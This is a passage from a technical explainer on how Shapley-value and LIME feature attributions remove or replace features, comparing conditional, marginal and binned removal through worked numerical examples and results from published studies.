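The sums run over all possible values of the removed features. The first step adds the probabilities of mutually exclusive cases, and the second uses the definition of conditional probability. The factor q(y | x_S, x_rest) is the model's output for a full input, so the right-hand side is the average of f over the removed features given the kept ones. Covert and colleagues prove that this average is the only subset extension of f consistent with q. They give separate proofs for classifiers and for regression models, whose output they interpret as an expected value.

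Suppose the output in the running example is the probability of a disease. Of every 100 patients, 50 have symptom 2, and 40 of those 50 also have symptom 1. The model gives the 40 a probability of 1 and the other 10 a probability of 0. Someone known only to have symptom 2 should therefore get 40/50, or 0.8. Marginal removal gives 0.5, which is inconsistent with the model's predictions for these 50 patients.

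Marginal removal can even produce values that fit no possible distribution. For the model x₁x₂, it gives 0.4 when neither symptom is kept and 0.5 when either one is kept. Read as probabilities, these values mean that 40% of patients have both symptoms and that half the patients with one symptom also have the other. Each symptom must then occur in 80% of patients, so 120% of patients (80 + 80 − 40) would have at least one symptom, which is impossible. Covert and colleagues accordingly class marginal removal as consistent with the data only when the features are independent.

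However, several other rules also pass the test if q doesn't have to match the data. Drawing each feature separately from its own column is consistent with a q in which the features are independent. Uniform draws are consistent with a uniform q, and a fixed baseline is consistent with a q that puts all its weight on the baseline. So the propositions establish that an analyst should average conditionally under q, but not which q to use. Covert and colleagues call the true data distribution the natural choice, which is an additional assumption.

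It also requires the analyst to choose which population to use. At a clinic where the two symptoms are equally common but unrelated, v({2}) would be 0.5, and the attributions for the same patient and model would return to (0.5, 0).

Covert and colleagues find some support in psychology for using the true distribution. Kahneman and Tversky found that when people imagine how a bad outcome could have been avoided, they tend to replace a surprising detail of the story with a more ordinary one. Conditional removal similarly weights alternative values for the removed features by how plausible they are alongside the kept ones. Covert and colleagues describe their review of this research as far from comprehensive, and this tendency is at best weak evidence about how to explain a model.

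The easiest premise to reject is that v(S) should be a prediction from partial information. An engineer who wants to know how the software computes its output may not care about such predictions, and Covert and colleagues accept that other removal rules may suit her better. Consistent predictions can also be incorrect, since any error f makes about the disease carries over to v(S) for every subset S.

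### Attributions as information

If we also assume that f gives the true probability of the label for every input, conditional removal measures how much information the features carry about the label. Under this assumption, conditional removal gives the true probability p(y | x_S) of an outcome y for any subset of kept values x_S. The pointwise mutual information between y and x_S is log p(y | x_S) − log p(y), the change in the log-probability of y on learning x_S. If an analyst explains the log-probability of the correct label instead of the probability, the value function therefore equals the pointwise mutual information plus a constant, log p(y).

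Suppose the disease occurs exactly when symptom 1 is present, so the model f = x₁ is optimal. For a patient with the disease and both symptoms, learning of symptom 1 raises the probability of disease from 0.5 to 1, which is 1 bit of information. Learning of symptom 2 alone raises it to 0.8, which is 0.68 bits. Together the symptoms provide 1 bit, which the Shapley value divides into 0.66 for symptom 1 and 0.34 for symptom 2. Averaged over all patients, symptom 2 provides only 0.28 bits, because it suggests the wrong diagnosis for the fifth of patients who have just one symptom.

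Covert and colleagues acknowledge that real models are rarely optimal, so the information interpretation is approximate. A weaker interpretation doesn't require an optimal model. If the value function compares the model's output for a subset of features with its output for all features, it measures the subset's information about what the model will predict. A bank could use such scores to learn which features predict its model's decision, but it would need evidence that the model is accurate before concluding that the same features predict who will default.

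### Simulating the missing values

The conditional distribution is unknown in practice, and it differs for every set of kept features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) separates the choice of removal rule from the method of approximating the Shapley sum, and classifies 24 algorithms by both. This distinction matters because sampling more masks makes the sum more accurate but does not correct a poor estimate of v(S).

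The obvious estimator uses only records that match the kept values exactly. It works for two binary symptoms but fails with many features or continuous measurements, where there may be no match. Most alternatives either simulate plausible values for the removed features and run f on each completed record, or train a model to predict the average output directly.

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proposed several ways of simulating the values of removed features. Its Gaussian method assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which the column means and a covariance matrix fully describe. Standard formulas then give the distribution of the removed features for any values of the kept ones. For example, if two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the kept one is 2,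 then the removed one has mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6. Marginal removal would draw it with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The Gaussian method takes little computation to fit because it uses one covariance matrix for every subset of features. But it can simulate impossible values, such as negative incomes, and its simulated values have a standard deviation of 0.6 whether the kept value is ordinary or extreme. It can handle categorical features only if the analyst first converts them to numbers.

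The Gaussian copula method preserves the distribution of each feature. A copula describes how features depend on each other, separately from their individual distributions. The method replaces each value with the normal score of the same rank, applies the Gaussian formulas to the scores, and converts the results back to the original scale. Simulated incomes then stay within the range of the data, but the method still assumes that the scores are jointly normal.

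When neither assumption is plausible, the analyst can use similar records. The nearest-case method of Aas and colleagues gives more weight to training records that are closer to the instance on the kept features. Each record supplies values for the removed features, and v(S) is the weighted average of the model's outputs. A bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. If it is small, the estimate depends on a few close records and is noisy. If it is large, the estimate includes dissimilar records and loses the dependence between features. As the bandwidth grows without limit, the method approaches marginal removal.

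Choosing the best bandwidth for every subset and every instance takes a lot of computation, so Aas and colleagues also tried one bandwidth per subset size and a single fixed value. A more basic difficulty is that few records are close to an instance on many features at once. In their experiments, using the nearest cases worked well with few kept features, but the Gaussian and copula methods did better with more. They therefore combined the methods, using nearest cases for up to three kept features and either the Gaussian or the copula method for larger sets.

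Generative models can learn more complicated dependence between features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) includes two that accept both numerical and categorical features. One fits a separate decision tree for every subset of kept features except the empty and full ones, which means 65,534 trees for sixteen features. Each tree splits on the kept features, and the method draws removed values from the training records that fall in the same leaf as the instance. The other, VAEAC, is a single neural network that learns to fill in randomly masked features and can handle any subset.

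### Learning the average output directly

An explanation needs only the conditional average of f, so simulating whole records is unnecessary. This average is the best prediction of f(X) from x_S under squared error, so ordinary regression can estimate it. In the running example, f is 1 for 80% of patients with symptom 2 and 0 for the other 20%. A regression that predicts one number c for all of these patients minimises 0.8(1 − c)² + 0.2c². The minimum is at c = 0.8, which is the value of v({2}).

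Separate regression fits a new model for each subset, using f's outputs as targets. Each model has a simple task, but the number of models doubles with every extra feature. A surrogate model g does the same job for all subsets at once by minimising:

E_X E_M [ ℓ( g(X ⊙ M, M), f(X) ) ]

Here M is a random mask, X ⊙ M sets the removed features to zero, and ℓ measures the error. The mask is also an input to g, so g can distinguish a removed feature from a real zero. The objective is a sum with one term per mask. A sufficiently flexible g can minimise each term separately, and it then returns E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] for every subset S. Frye and colleagues showed a similar result for squared error, and Covert and colleagues extended it to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

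The proof requires masks drawn independently of the inputs. Suppose a program hides symptom 1 only for patients who have it. The mask then reveals the hidden value. Every training example with that mask has an output of 1, so the surrogate learns to return 1 instead of 0.8 when symptom 1 is hidden. Covert and colleagues point out that L2X, an early surrogate-based method, breaks this requirement, so it may not approximate the conditional average.

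The masks must also include ones that keep only a few features and ones that keep nearly all of them. With 20 features, choosing uniformly among all masks keeps between 5 and 15 features about 99% of the time, so the surrogate would rarely train on the sparse and nearly complete inputs that get large weights in the Shapley formula. To avoid this, Covert and colleagues first draw the number of features to keep and then choose which ones.

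Olsen and colleagues show how to use any regression model as a surrogate by creating a training row for every mask of every record. For 1,000 records, this produces 254,000 rows if there are 8 features and 65,534,000 if there are 16. A neural network can instead be trained on masks sampled during training, but it then has to generalise to masks that were rarely or never sampled.

Developers who are still building a model can train it with masked features from the start:

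E_XY E_S [ ℓ( F(X_S), Y ) ]

F is now trained to predict the real label Y, and F with no features removed is the model to explain. This approach needs no second model, but it cannot explain an existing model without retraining it. At the optimum, F(x_S) is the true probability of the label given x_S, which equals the average of F's full-input predictions conditional on x_S. If F is imperfect, F(x_S) may differ from that average.

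The original IME method (2009) trains a separate model on the labels for each subset and requires every model to be optimal. Regression on f's outputs does not require f to be accurate. If f has a systematic error, a regression on its outputs reproduces the error, but a model trained on the labels may correct it. IME's attributions would then include the difference between the two models as if removing the features had caused it.

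| Estimator | What it fits for d features | What must hold for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | one mean vector and covariance matrix | features are jointly normal |
| Gaussian copula | the same, on normal scores | the scores are jointly normal |
| Nearest cases | a bandwidth | enough records are close on the kept features |
| Tree per subset | 2^d − 2 trees | records in a leaf have similar conditional distributions |
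| VAEAC | one network | the network learns every conditional distribution |
| Separate regressions | 2^d − 2 regressions | each regression can fit the average output |
| Surrogate | one model | it is near-optimal for every mask, with independent masks |
| Masked training | the original model, retrained | the model is near-optimal for every mask, with independent masks |
| Separate models on labels | up to 2^d − 2 extra models | every model is near-optimal |

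The first five need many runs of f for each mask. The last four need one prediction per mask after training, so they suit an analyst with thousands of predictions to explain.

### Accuracy in simulations

Researchers cannot measure the error of a conditional estimate on real data, because the true conditional distribution is unknown. Aas and colleagues therefore simulated data from known distributions, where they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. Their experiments with three features combined a linear or piecewise constant model with Gaussian, skewed or two-peaked data. Each experiment used ten training sets of 2,000 records and 1,000 test cases in total. They compared their methods with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses marginal removal, and measured the mean absolute error of the attributions.

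With a linear model and Gaussian features, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but every other method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The Gaussian method was generally the most accurate, as expected, since it assumes Gaussian features.

The Gaussian formulas give the size of KernelSHAP's disadvantage in this set-up. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with all correlations equal to 0.5, and an instance with values (1, 0, 0), marginal removal gives attributions of (1, 0, 0), while the exact conditional values are about (1.44, −0.22, −0.22). The second and third features get negative scores because their values are zero, whereas the high first feature would suggest positive values.

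| Correlation | Mean absolute error of exact marginal removal |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.98 | 0.11 |

These errors are averages over instances, for which a typical marginal attribution is about 0.8. The error shrinks at very high correlations because the three features then have nearly equal values, so both rules divide the total almost evenly. At a correlation of 0.05, marginal removal is only slightly wrong, and the other methods could beat it because dependence among three features is easy to estimate from 2,000 records. The 0.05 threshold is therefore a poor guide for a dataset with fifty columns.

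Olsen and colleagues ran a broader comparison, varying the data distribution, the strength of dependence, the size of the training set and the complexity of the model. Parametric methods, such as the Gaussian and the copula, were the most accurate when their assumptions were correct or nearly so. When the distribution was unknown, the best options were generative models and regressions similar in form to the model being explained. Their recommendation also depends on the workload, because regression methods are often slow to train and quick to use, while simulation methods are the reverse. Regression may therefore suit a bank that explains every loan decision, and simulation may suit an analyst examining a single disputed one.

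Covert and colleagues tested a surrogate on census data with 12 features, few enough that they could train a separate model for every subset. Across explanations for 256 people, the surrogate's results were closest on average to those of the separate models, but it also made more large errors than the other methods. Marginal removal was sometimes competitive, and gave almost the same results as drawing each feature separately. Covert and colleagues infer that the features in this dataset were only weakly dependent, or that the model did not capture the dependence. The separate models were trained on labels and the surrogate on f's outputs, so some of the difference between their results may not be estimation error.

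### Recent work on estimation and uncertainty

Enouen and Liu link conditional Shapley values to generalized additive models, which predict by adding up one function per feature. They train such a model with masks, so that its terms give the Shapley values in a single pass. To check whether SHAP scores are trustworthy for a dataset, they suggest testing whether an additive model can match the original model's accuracy. If it cannot, the original model relies on interactions that one score per feature will obscure.

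Passing the check is weaker evidence when features are correlated. The running example passes easily because its model, x₁, is already additive. Yet symptom 1 alone raises the expected output by 0.5, symptom 2 alone raises it by 0.3, and together they raise it by 0.5, not 0.8. Conditional removal treats the overlap of −0.3 as an interaction and divides it equally, so a patient with both symptoms gets scores of 0.35 for symptom 1 and 0.15 for symptom 2. For a patient with symptom 1 only, the exact score for symptom 1 is 0.65. An additive model has to give symptom 1 the same score for both patients, so it cannot match both exact scores. This is consistent with the theory in *INSTASHAP*, where Enouen and Liu prove that correlation makes the class of additive models strictly larger than the class without such interactions.

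Point estimates also do not show how uncertain the scores are. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) develops confidence intervals for a global measure, a feature's average contribution to predicting the model's output across a dataset. The method fits a copula on part of the data and evaluates importance on the rest, rotating the parts so that no record is evaluated with a copula it helped to fit.

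Gnasso also corrects a bias from using a finite number of simulated values. The measure depends on the squared difference between f(x) and v(S), and noise in the estimate of v(S) inflates that square on average. In the running example with only symptom 2 kept, the true squared difference for the patient is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Estimating v({2}) from 20 draws adds 0.16/20 = 0.008 on average, an overestimate of one fifth. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, computes the difference from each half, and multiplies the two results. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the bias disappears.

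In a simulation with 500 records and five features, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of 100 repetitions, depending on the feature, which is compatible with 95% given so few repetitions. But the features were independent, so marginal and conditional removal had the same target, and the copula had the correct form. If the copula has the wrong form, the interval centres on the wrong value. Gnasso bounds the resulting bias, but calculating the bound requires knowing how far the fitted copula is from the true one. The intervals also do not apply to an individual patient's score, which is harder to handle because few records lie close to any one instance.

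Gaps in the original data add another source of error. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, study data from hospitals and other sites that each lack whole groups of measurements. When the gaps were filled in before computing global Shapley values, the mean squared error was up to 3.1 times that of methods that left them unfilled. These tests used marginal removal. Conditional estimates may be more affected by this error, since the relations between features are learned from the same filled-in records.

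### When marginal removal is closer to the conditional value

An analyst who wants conditional attributions may get a more accurate answer from marginal removal. The error from ignoring dependence between features can be small, and estimating the conditional distribution introduces other errors. In the running example, marginal removal puts v({2}) at 0.5 when the true value is 0.8, an error of 0.3. Estimating the share from n matching patients has a typical error of 0.4/√n, which is already below 0.3 with two patients. If the true share were 0.55, marginal removal would be off by only 0.05, and the conditional estimate would need about 100 matching patients to be more accurate.

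The number of matching patients falls quickly as more features are kept. In a dataset of 2,000 records, a combination of ten balanced and weakly related binary features has about two exact matches on average. Parametric methods avoid this shortage by using all the records to estimate the dependence between features, but if they assume the wrong form, more data will not remove the error. Marginal removal is therefore most competitive when dependence is weak, the dataset is small relative to the number of features, and no simple distribution fits.

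Checking that the attributions add up will not expose a bad estimate. If the estimate of v({2}) is too high by 0.1, symptom 2 gains 0.05 and symptom 1 loses 0.05, so the total is still correct.

Held-out records give a better test, because the true conditional average has the lowest possible squared error as a prediction of f(X) from the kept features. The analyst can therefore compare estimators by how well they predict f on new records. Among patients with symptom 2, an estimate of 0.8 has a mean squared error of 0.16, while marginal removal's 0.5 has 0.25. The difference, 0.09, is the square of marginal removal's error of 0.3. If marginal removal has the lower mean squared error over the relevant subsets, the conditional estimator adds more error than it removes.

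The test assumes that the conditional average is the right target. Gnasso treats the marginal and conditional versions as answers to different questions. For someone who wants the effect of setting the model's inputs by hand, the correct value of v({2}) is 0.5, not 0.8.

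## How LIME rebuilds tables, text and images

LIME's general algorithm does not specify how to remove features. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the sampling, weighting and fitting in detail, but about rebuilding they say only that the software recovers an input in the original format from each mask. The removal rule differs for text, images and tables, and the one for tables is neither the marginal nor the conditional removal described above.

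### From masks to a short list of weights

LIME begins with the steps described earlier. Once the analyst has chosen the simplified features, the software draws N random masks z′, rebuilds an input z from each and runs the model to get f(z). Two more steps turn these outputs into scores:

1. The software gives each rebuilt input a proximity weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures distance from the instance and σ is the kernel width.
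2. It fits a linear model g to the masks, using at most K features, to minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

The proximity weights make the explanation local. A rebuilt input with a weight of 0.5 counts half as much in the fit as one with a weight of 1, so g can be wrong about distant inputs as long as it is accurate near the instance. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images.

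LIME limits each explanation to K features to keep it short. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so LIME selects them with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero, and then refits the selected features by least squares. In 2016, explaining a prediction took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples on a laptop, and about ten minutes for the Inception image network.

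The linear model g may fit the original model badly even close to the instance. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the sampled inputs and showing the result to the user. This check compares g with the original model's outputs on the rebuilt inputs, so it cannot show whether the replacement values were sensible.

### Text: deleting words

For text, each mask entry stands for a word, and LIME removes a word by deleting it. The introductory post in the LIME code repository gives the example "I hate this movie", for which LIME queries the classifier on versions such as "I hate movie" and "I this movie". For a classifier that works on word counts, deleting every copy of a word is the same as setting its count to zero.

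Users can check this kind of removal by hand. In the post's example, a random forest gave a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME gave the words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should lower the probability to 0.31. The forest's output after the deletion was close to that figure.

In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) derived a formula for the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. These values are linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau also showed that the explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees.

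In the simplest linear case, a classifier multiplies each word's count by a weight and adds up the results. Deleting a word then lowers the output by its weight times its count, and LIME recovers that product. But many text classifiers first adjust for document length, so deleting one word also changes how much the others contribute. Suppose a model returns the share of words that are "hate". For "I hate this movie" the output is 1/4, and deleting "this" raises it to 1/3. LIME therefore gives "this" a negative score, although the model checks only for "hate". That score correctly describes the effect of deletion, but it would have been zero if the software had replaced "this" with another neutral word.

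### Images: recolouring patches

For images, the mask has one entry per superpixel, or patch. In the 2016 paper, LIME turns removed patches grey. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that the software, by default, divides the photograph into superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift and fills each removed patch with its own mean colour. To get the 2016 version, an analyst has to fill every removed patch with the same colour.

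Superpixels group similar pixels, so a patch's mean colour is often close to the colours it replaces. A patch of clear blue sky barely changes when LIME removes it, so its score is close to zero however much the classifier relies on blue sky. The mean colour causes this problem with any uniform patch, not just with grey ones as a fixed grey does. The default mean fill also fails the test that a removal rule must not depend on the removed values, because LIME computes the fill from the removed pixels. Covert and colleagues classify LIME for images as inserting default values, which describes the paper's grey better than the software's mean.

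For example, a model might return the average brightness of a photograph. Replacing a patch with its own mean doesn't change that average, so LIME gives every patch a score of exactly zero. If LIME fills the patches with black instead, each patch's score is the brightness it contributes to the average.

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that image explanations also approach a fixed limit as the number of samples grows, and that this limit is similar to the sum of integrated gradients over each superpixel. For a linear model, the two are equal if integrated gradients uses the fully recoloured image as its baseline. Both methods then score a superpixel by multiplying each pixel's weight in the model by the difference between the pixel and its replacement, and adding up the results. The fill colour therefore acts as a baseline, which the software builds from the photograph itself by default.

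Garreau and Mardaoui also studied simple shape detectors, such as one that returns 1 if every pixel in a shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. When the detector returns 1, recolouring a patch changes the output only if the fill darkens at least one of those pixels to the threshold or below. If the shape lies on a uniformly bright patch, filling the patch with its mean colour leaves the output at 1, while filling it with black changes the output to 0. The scores also depend on how the superpixels divide the shape. Suppose the shape covers k patches and filling any one of them changes the output to 0. If the software keeps each patch with probability one half and weights all masks equally, each of these patches gets a coefficient of 1/2^(k−1). A shape inside one patch therefore gives that patch a score of 1, while the same shape spread over five patches gives each of them 1/16.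 Those five scores add up to only 5/16, although the detector's output falls from 1 to 0 when the shape disappears.

Flat patches also make photographs unrealistic. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes LIME-G, which fills the removed regions with synthesised content and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged.

### Tables: moving a value to another bin

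Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that LIME began as a method for text and images, and that the rule for tables comes from the public software. By default, LIME divides continuous features into quartiles, according to its API reference. The source code gives the details, and a copy of the file *lime_tabular* is available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code.

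The software cuts each continuous column at its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which produces four bins with about a quarter of the training records in each. For every sample and every column, it draws a bin at random, with probabilities equal to the bins' shares of the training data. The mask entry is 1 if the drawn bin contains the instance's value, and 0 otherwise. The software then draws a number from a normal distribution with the drawn bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.

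For tables, LIME chooses the replacement value first and then derives the mask from it. A zero in the mask means the replacement falls in a different bin from the original value. For a categorical feature such as occupation, LIME draws a category in proportion to its frequency in the training data, and a zero means the category differs from the original.

A one in the mask means that the feature stays in the same bin, though its value may change. The code redraws every number in every sample except the first, which is the instance itself. If a patient's temperature is 39.4°C and the bin runs from 38°C to 40°C, a sample with a one for temperature may contain 38.3°C. A reconstruction function should return the original input when the mask is all ones, but LIME's returns a random record from the same set of bins.

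All-ones masks, which keep every feature, are rare. With ten features in quartile bins, a sample matches the instance on 2.5 features on average, and the chance that it matches on all ten is about one in a million. The software draws 5,000 samples by default, so the original instance is usually the only one with an all-ones mask. Because each column is drawn separately, the samples don't preserve correlations between columns.

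### One feature and four bins

Suppose the model is f(x) = x, and its single feature has values spread evenly between 0 and 4. The quartile bins run from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, with means of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. If the instance is 3.5, the outputs for samples with a mask entry of 1 average 3.5. Samples with a mask entry of 0 come from the other three bins, and their outputs average (0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5)/3 = 1.5. The LIME coefficient is the difference, 2.0, apart from sampling noise.

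Marginal removal compares 3.5 with the average over the whole column, which is 2, so the Shapley value is 1.5. That average includes records from the instance's own bin, which LIME excludes from its comparison group.

For an instance of 3.9, the marginal Shapley value rises to 1.9, but the LIME coefficient is still 2.0 because the instance is in the same bin.

| Instance | Bin | LIME coefficient | Marginal Shapley value |
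|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1 to 2 | −0.67 | −0.1 |
| 2.1 | 2 to 3 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| 2.9 | 2 to 3 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 3.1 | 3 to 4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 3.5 | 3 to 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3.9 | 3 to 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The LIME coefficient triples between 2.9 and 3.1, where the model's output rises by 0.2, but stays the same between 3.1 and 3.9, where the output rises by 0.8.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for any bounded model, two instances that share a bin on every feature get the same explanation, up to sampling noise. They confirmed this on a wine dataset by sampling new instances from the same bins as the original, and the explanations were indistinguishable. Explanations are therefore stable within a set of bins and unstable at the edges, which Garreau and von Luxburg suggest may explain the instability other researchers had observed in LIME. For the same reason, LIME's linear model cannot match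 the model's output at every instance. In the example, g predicts 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.5 for every instance between 3 and 4.

The user can at least see the bin, because LIME labels the score with a range instead of the exact value, such as "x > 3.00" for the top bin in the example. Read literally, the score applies to the range as a whole, which can mislead when the model behaves differently at different points within it. Suppose that f returns 1 if x is above 3.5 and 0 otherwise, as a small decision tree might. Half of the replacement values between 3 and 4 are above the threshold, so LIME gives the range a coefficient of 0.5. An instance with x = 3.2 gets this positive score even though its output is 0, the lowest the model can return. Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME produces misleading artefacts of this general kind for tree-based models.

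### What the replacement reveals

Covert and colleagues object that LIME's rule for tables does not fully remove a feature, because the replacement depends on the original value. In the example above, LIME replaces the value 3.5 with one from the three lower bins, which gives an average output of 1.5. It replaces 0.5 with one from the three upper bins, which gives an average of 2.5. You can therefore still tell from the average output after removal which instance had the higher value.

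When features are binary, the replacement value depends entirely on the instance, because the only other value is the opposite one. For the patient with both symptoms, removing both features always produces a patient with neither, and the model f = x₁ returns 0. The model returns 1 if both features are removed for a patient with neither symptom, because this produces a patient with both. Covert and colleagues describe the rule as averaging over a replacement distribution, and that distribution changes with the instance.

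The objection is serious for anyone who wants v(S) to be a prediction from partial information. It matters less for a user who wants to know what sets this value apart from other values, because excluding the instance's own bin helps show that. In Merrick and Taly's hiring example, where 90% of the applicants were men, marginal removal gave being male an attribution of only 0.10. LIME gives it a coefficient of 1 whatever the share of men, because it compares men only with women. In this example and for the instance of 3.5, the marginal Shapley value equals the LIME coefficient multiplied by the share of records outside the instance's bin (1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and 2.0 × 0.75 = 1.5).

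### The limit for tables

The theorem of Garreau and von Luxburg gives the coefficients that LIME approaches for tables with continuous features. It assumes bins of equal probability, no feature selection and no penalty in the final regression. The software does apply a small penalty by default, but with 5,000 samples and the usual kernel width it makes almost no difference. The formula can be rearranged into a simple difference:

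φⱼ = (weighted average of f when feature j is in the instance's bin) − (weighted average of f when it is in another bin)

The averages are over the software's random samples, weighted by proximity. A feature unused by the model does not change either average, so its coefficient is zero. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the coefficient for feature j depends only on the function of j.

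The guarantee is loose in practice. For a model with ten features in quartile bins and outputs between −1 and 1, the theorem requires roughly 10²⁰ samples to give a 95% chance that the whole set of coefficients is within 0.1 of its limit. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments on linear models with 10 and 20 features, the average results from 5,000 samples closely matched the predicted limits. Individual runs still varied, so the researchers advise taking as many samples as possible.

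### How local the default is

For tables, the distance in the proximity weight depends only on how many features have changed bin. The default kernel width in the code is 0.75 × √d, where d is the number of features. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75d), which is slightly larger. With the width in the code, a sample in which every feature has changed bin gets a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for the instance itself. This weight is the same for any number of features, because the width grows in proportion to √d.

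The weight is a product of one factor per feature, so weighting the samples has the same effect as changing how often each feature stays in its bin. For ten features, the default kernel raises that frequency from 25% to about 27%. The explanation is therefore close to an average over the whole table. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the kernel becomes redundant at large widths.

The kernel width doesn't affect the limiting coefficients for a linear model, but it can reverse the sign of a score for a model with interactions. Suppose a model has two features, each with four bins. Moving feature 1 into the patient's bin raises the output by 1 if feature 2 is also in the patient's bin and lowers it by 1 otherwise. Feature 1 therefore raises the output for this patient. Its LIME coefficient is 0.42 with a kernel width of 0.5, but −0.32 with the default width of 1.06, because at that width the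 samples with feature 2 in another bin carry most of the weight. Garreau and von Luxburg observed such a sign change in a model trained on the wine data and call it worrying.

Narrowing the kernel is a risky remedy because few samples then have appreciable weight, so the scores are noisier and the regression penalty starts to matter. In the wine experiment, the coefficients shrank to zero as the width approached zero. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory, but a larger width also makes the explanation less local.

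### Bins that cancel a feature

The choice of bins can remove a feature from the explanation. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the model's weight times the difference between the mean of the instance's bin and the average of the other bins' means. If that difference is zero, the coefficient is zero for every instance in the bin, however large the model's weight.

With values spread evenly from 0 to 4, the coefficient cannot be zero with four bins, but it is zero in the middle bin of five. A value of 2.3 has a coefficient of 0.67 with four bins and zero with five. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this effect on a linear model with ten evenly spread features, where going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

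Skewed data can produce the same result with the default quartiles. If replacement incomes average $10,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $90,000 in the four bins, the other three bins together have the same average as the third, so LIME gives income a score of zero for anyone in the third bin. That is reasonable for someone who earns exactly $40,000, the overall average, because marginal removal would also give zero. But someone in the same bin who earns $55,000 also gets zero from LIME, while marginal removal would credit the extra $15,000.

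*Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis by Garreau and von Luxburg, showed that changing the kernel width could make important features disappear in a simplified version of LIME. In the default version, the kernel width cannot do this for a linear model, but the number of bins can.

Analysts can switch the bins off. The software then draws each continuous feature from a normal distribution with the column's standard deviation, centred on the column's mean unless the user asks to centre it on the instance. The regression uses these sampled values instead of a mask, standardised by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For f(x) = x with values spread evenly from 0 to 4, the coefficient is the slope times the standard deviation, about 1.15, whether the instance is 0.5 or 3.9. It measures how sensitive the model is to the feature and no longer gives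 the contribution of the instance's value.

The repository's list of planned work includes better alternatives to bins and better ways to sample around a record. The suggestions include drawing columns from the training data as if they were independent, and some form of conditional sampling.

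## How SHAP rebuilds inputs and how it differs from LIME

SHAP refers to a definition, a family of algorithms and a Python package, which do not all remove features in the same way. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional removal, but most of the software uses marginal removal. Their paper links the two through a chain of approximations.

### From conditional averages to mean values

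The chain has three versions of the value function:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], by definition

v(S) ≈ E[f(x_S, X_rest)], if the features are independent

v(S) ≈ f(x_S, E[X_rest]), if the model is also linear

The definition uses conditional removal, which needs a separate distribution for every set of kept features. The next line approximates this with marginal removal, which needs only a background sample. The last line simplifies further by using a fixed baseline of column means, which needs only one model run per mask.

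If both assumptions are true, the three versions agree. Otherwise, all three can differ. They do for the model f = x₁x₂ and the two symptoms from the earlier examples, where 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only symptom 1 and 10% have only symptom 2. The patient here has only symptom 1, so the model's output is 0.

| Kept features | Conditional | Marginal | Mean values |
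|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| symptom 1 (present) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| symptom 2 (absent) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution of symptom 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Attribution of symptom 2 | −0.6 | −0.45 | −0.375 |

Symptom 2 is likely when symptom 1 is present, so under conditional removal, knowing that symptom 1 is present doubles the expected output from 0.4 to 0.8. Marginal removal does not account for that link and gives symptom 1 only a quarter as much credit as conditional removal does. Mean substitution also lowers the baseline output φ₀ from 0.4 to 0.25, so its scores sum to −0.25 instead of −0.4.

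Independence still matters for a linear model, because conditional removal can give different scores without it, as it did for f = x₁. Lundberg and Lee give the linear case as φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), with φ₀ equal to the model's intercept. That φ₀ is correct only if the weighted feature means sum to zero, as they do when every feature has a mean of zero. In general, φ₀ must be the average prediction for φ₀ and the scores to add up to the output.

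The documentation of the SHAP package still describes averaging over background samples as a way to approximate conditional expectations. A larger background reduces sampling noise but does not bring the scores closer to the conditional ones, though the documentation could suggest that it does. For the patient above, the score for symptom 1 settles at 0.05 as the background grows, while the conditional score is 0.2.

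### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley value is the only additive method that satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency, and missingness has no effect on a complete table row, as explained earlier. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's attribution must not fall.

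The theorem holds only for a given h_x, so each column of the table contains the unique Shapley values for its own value function.

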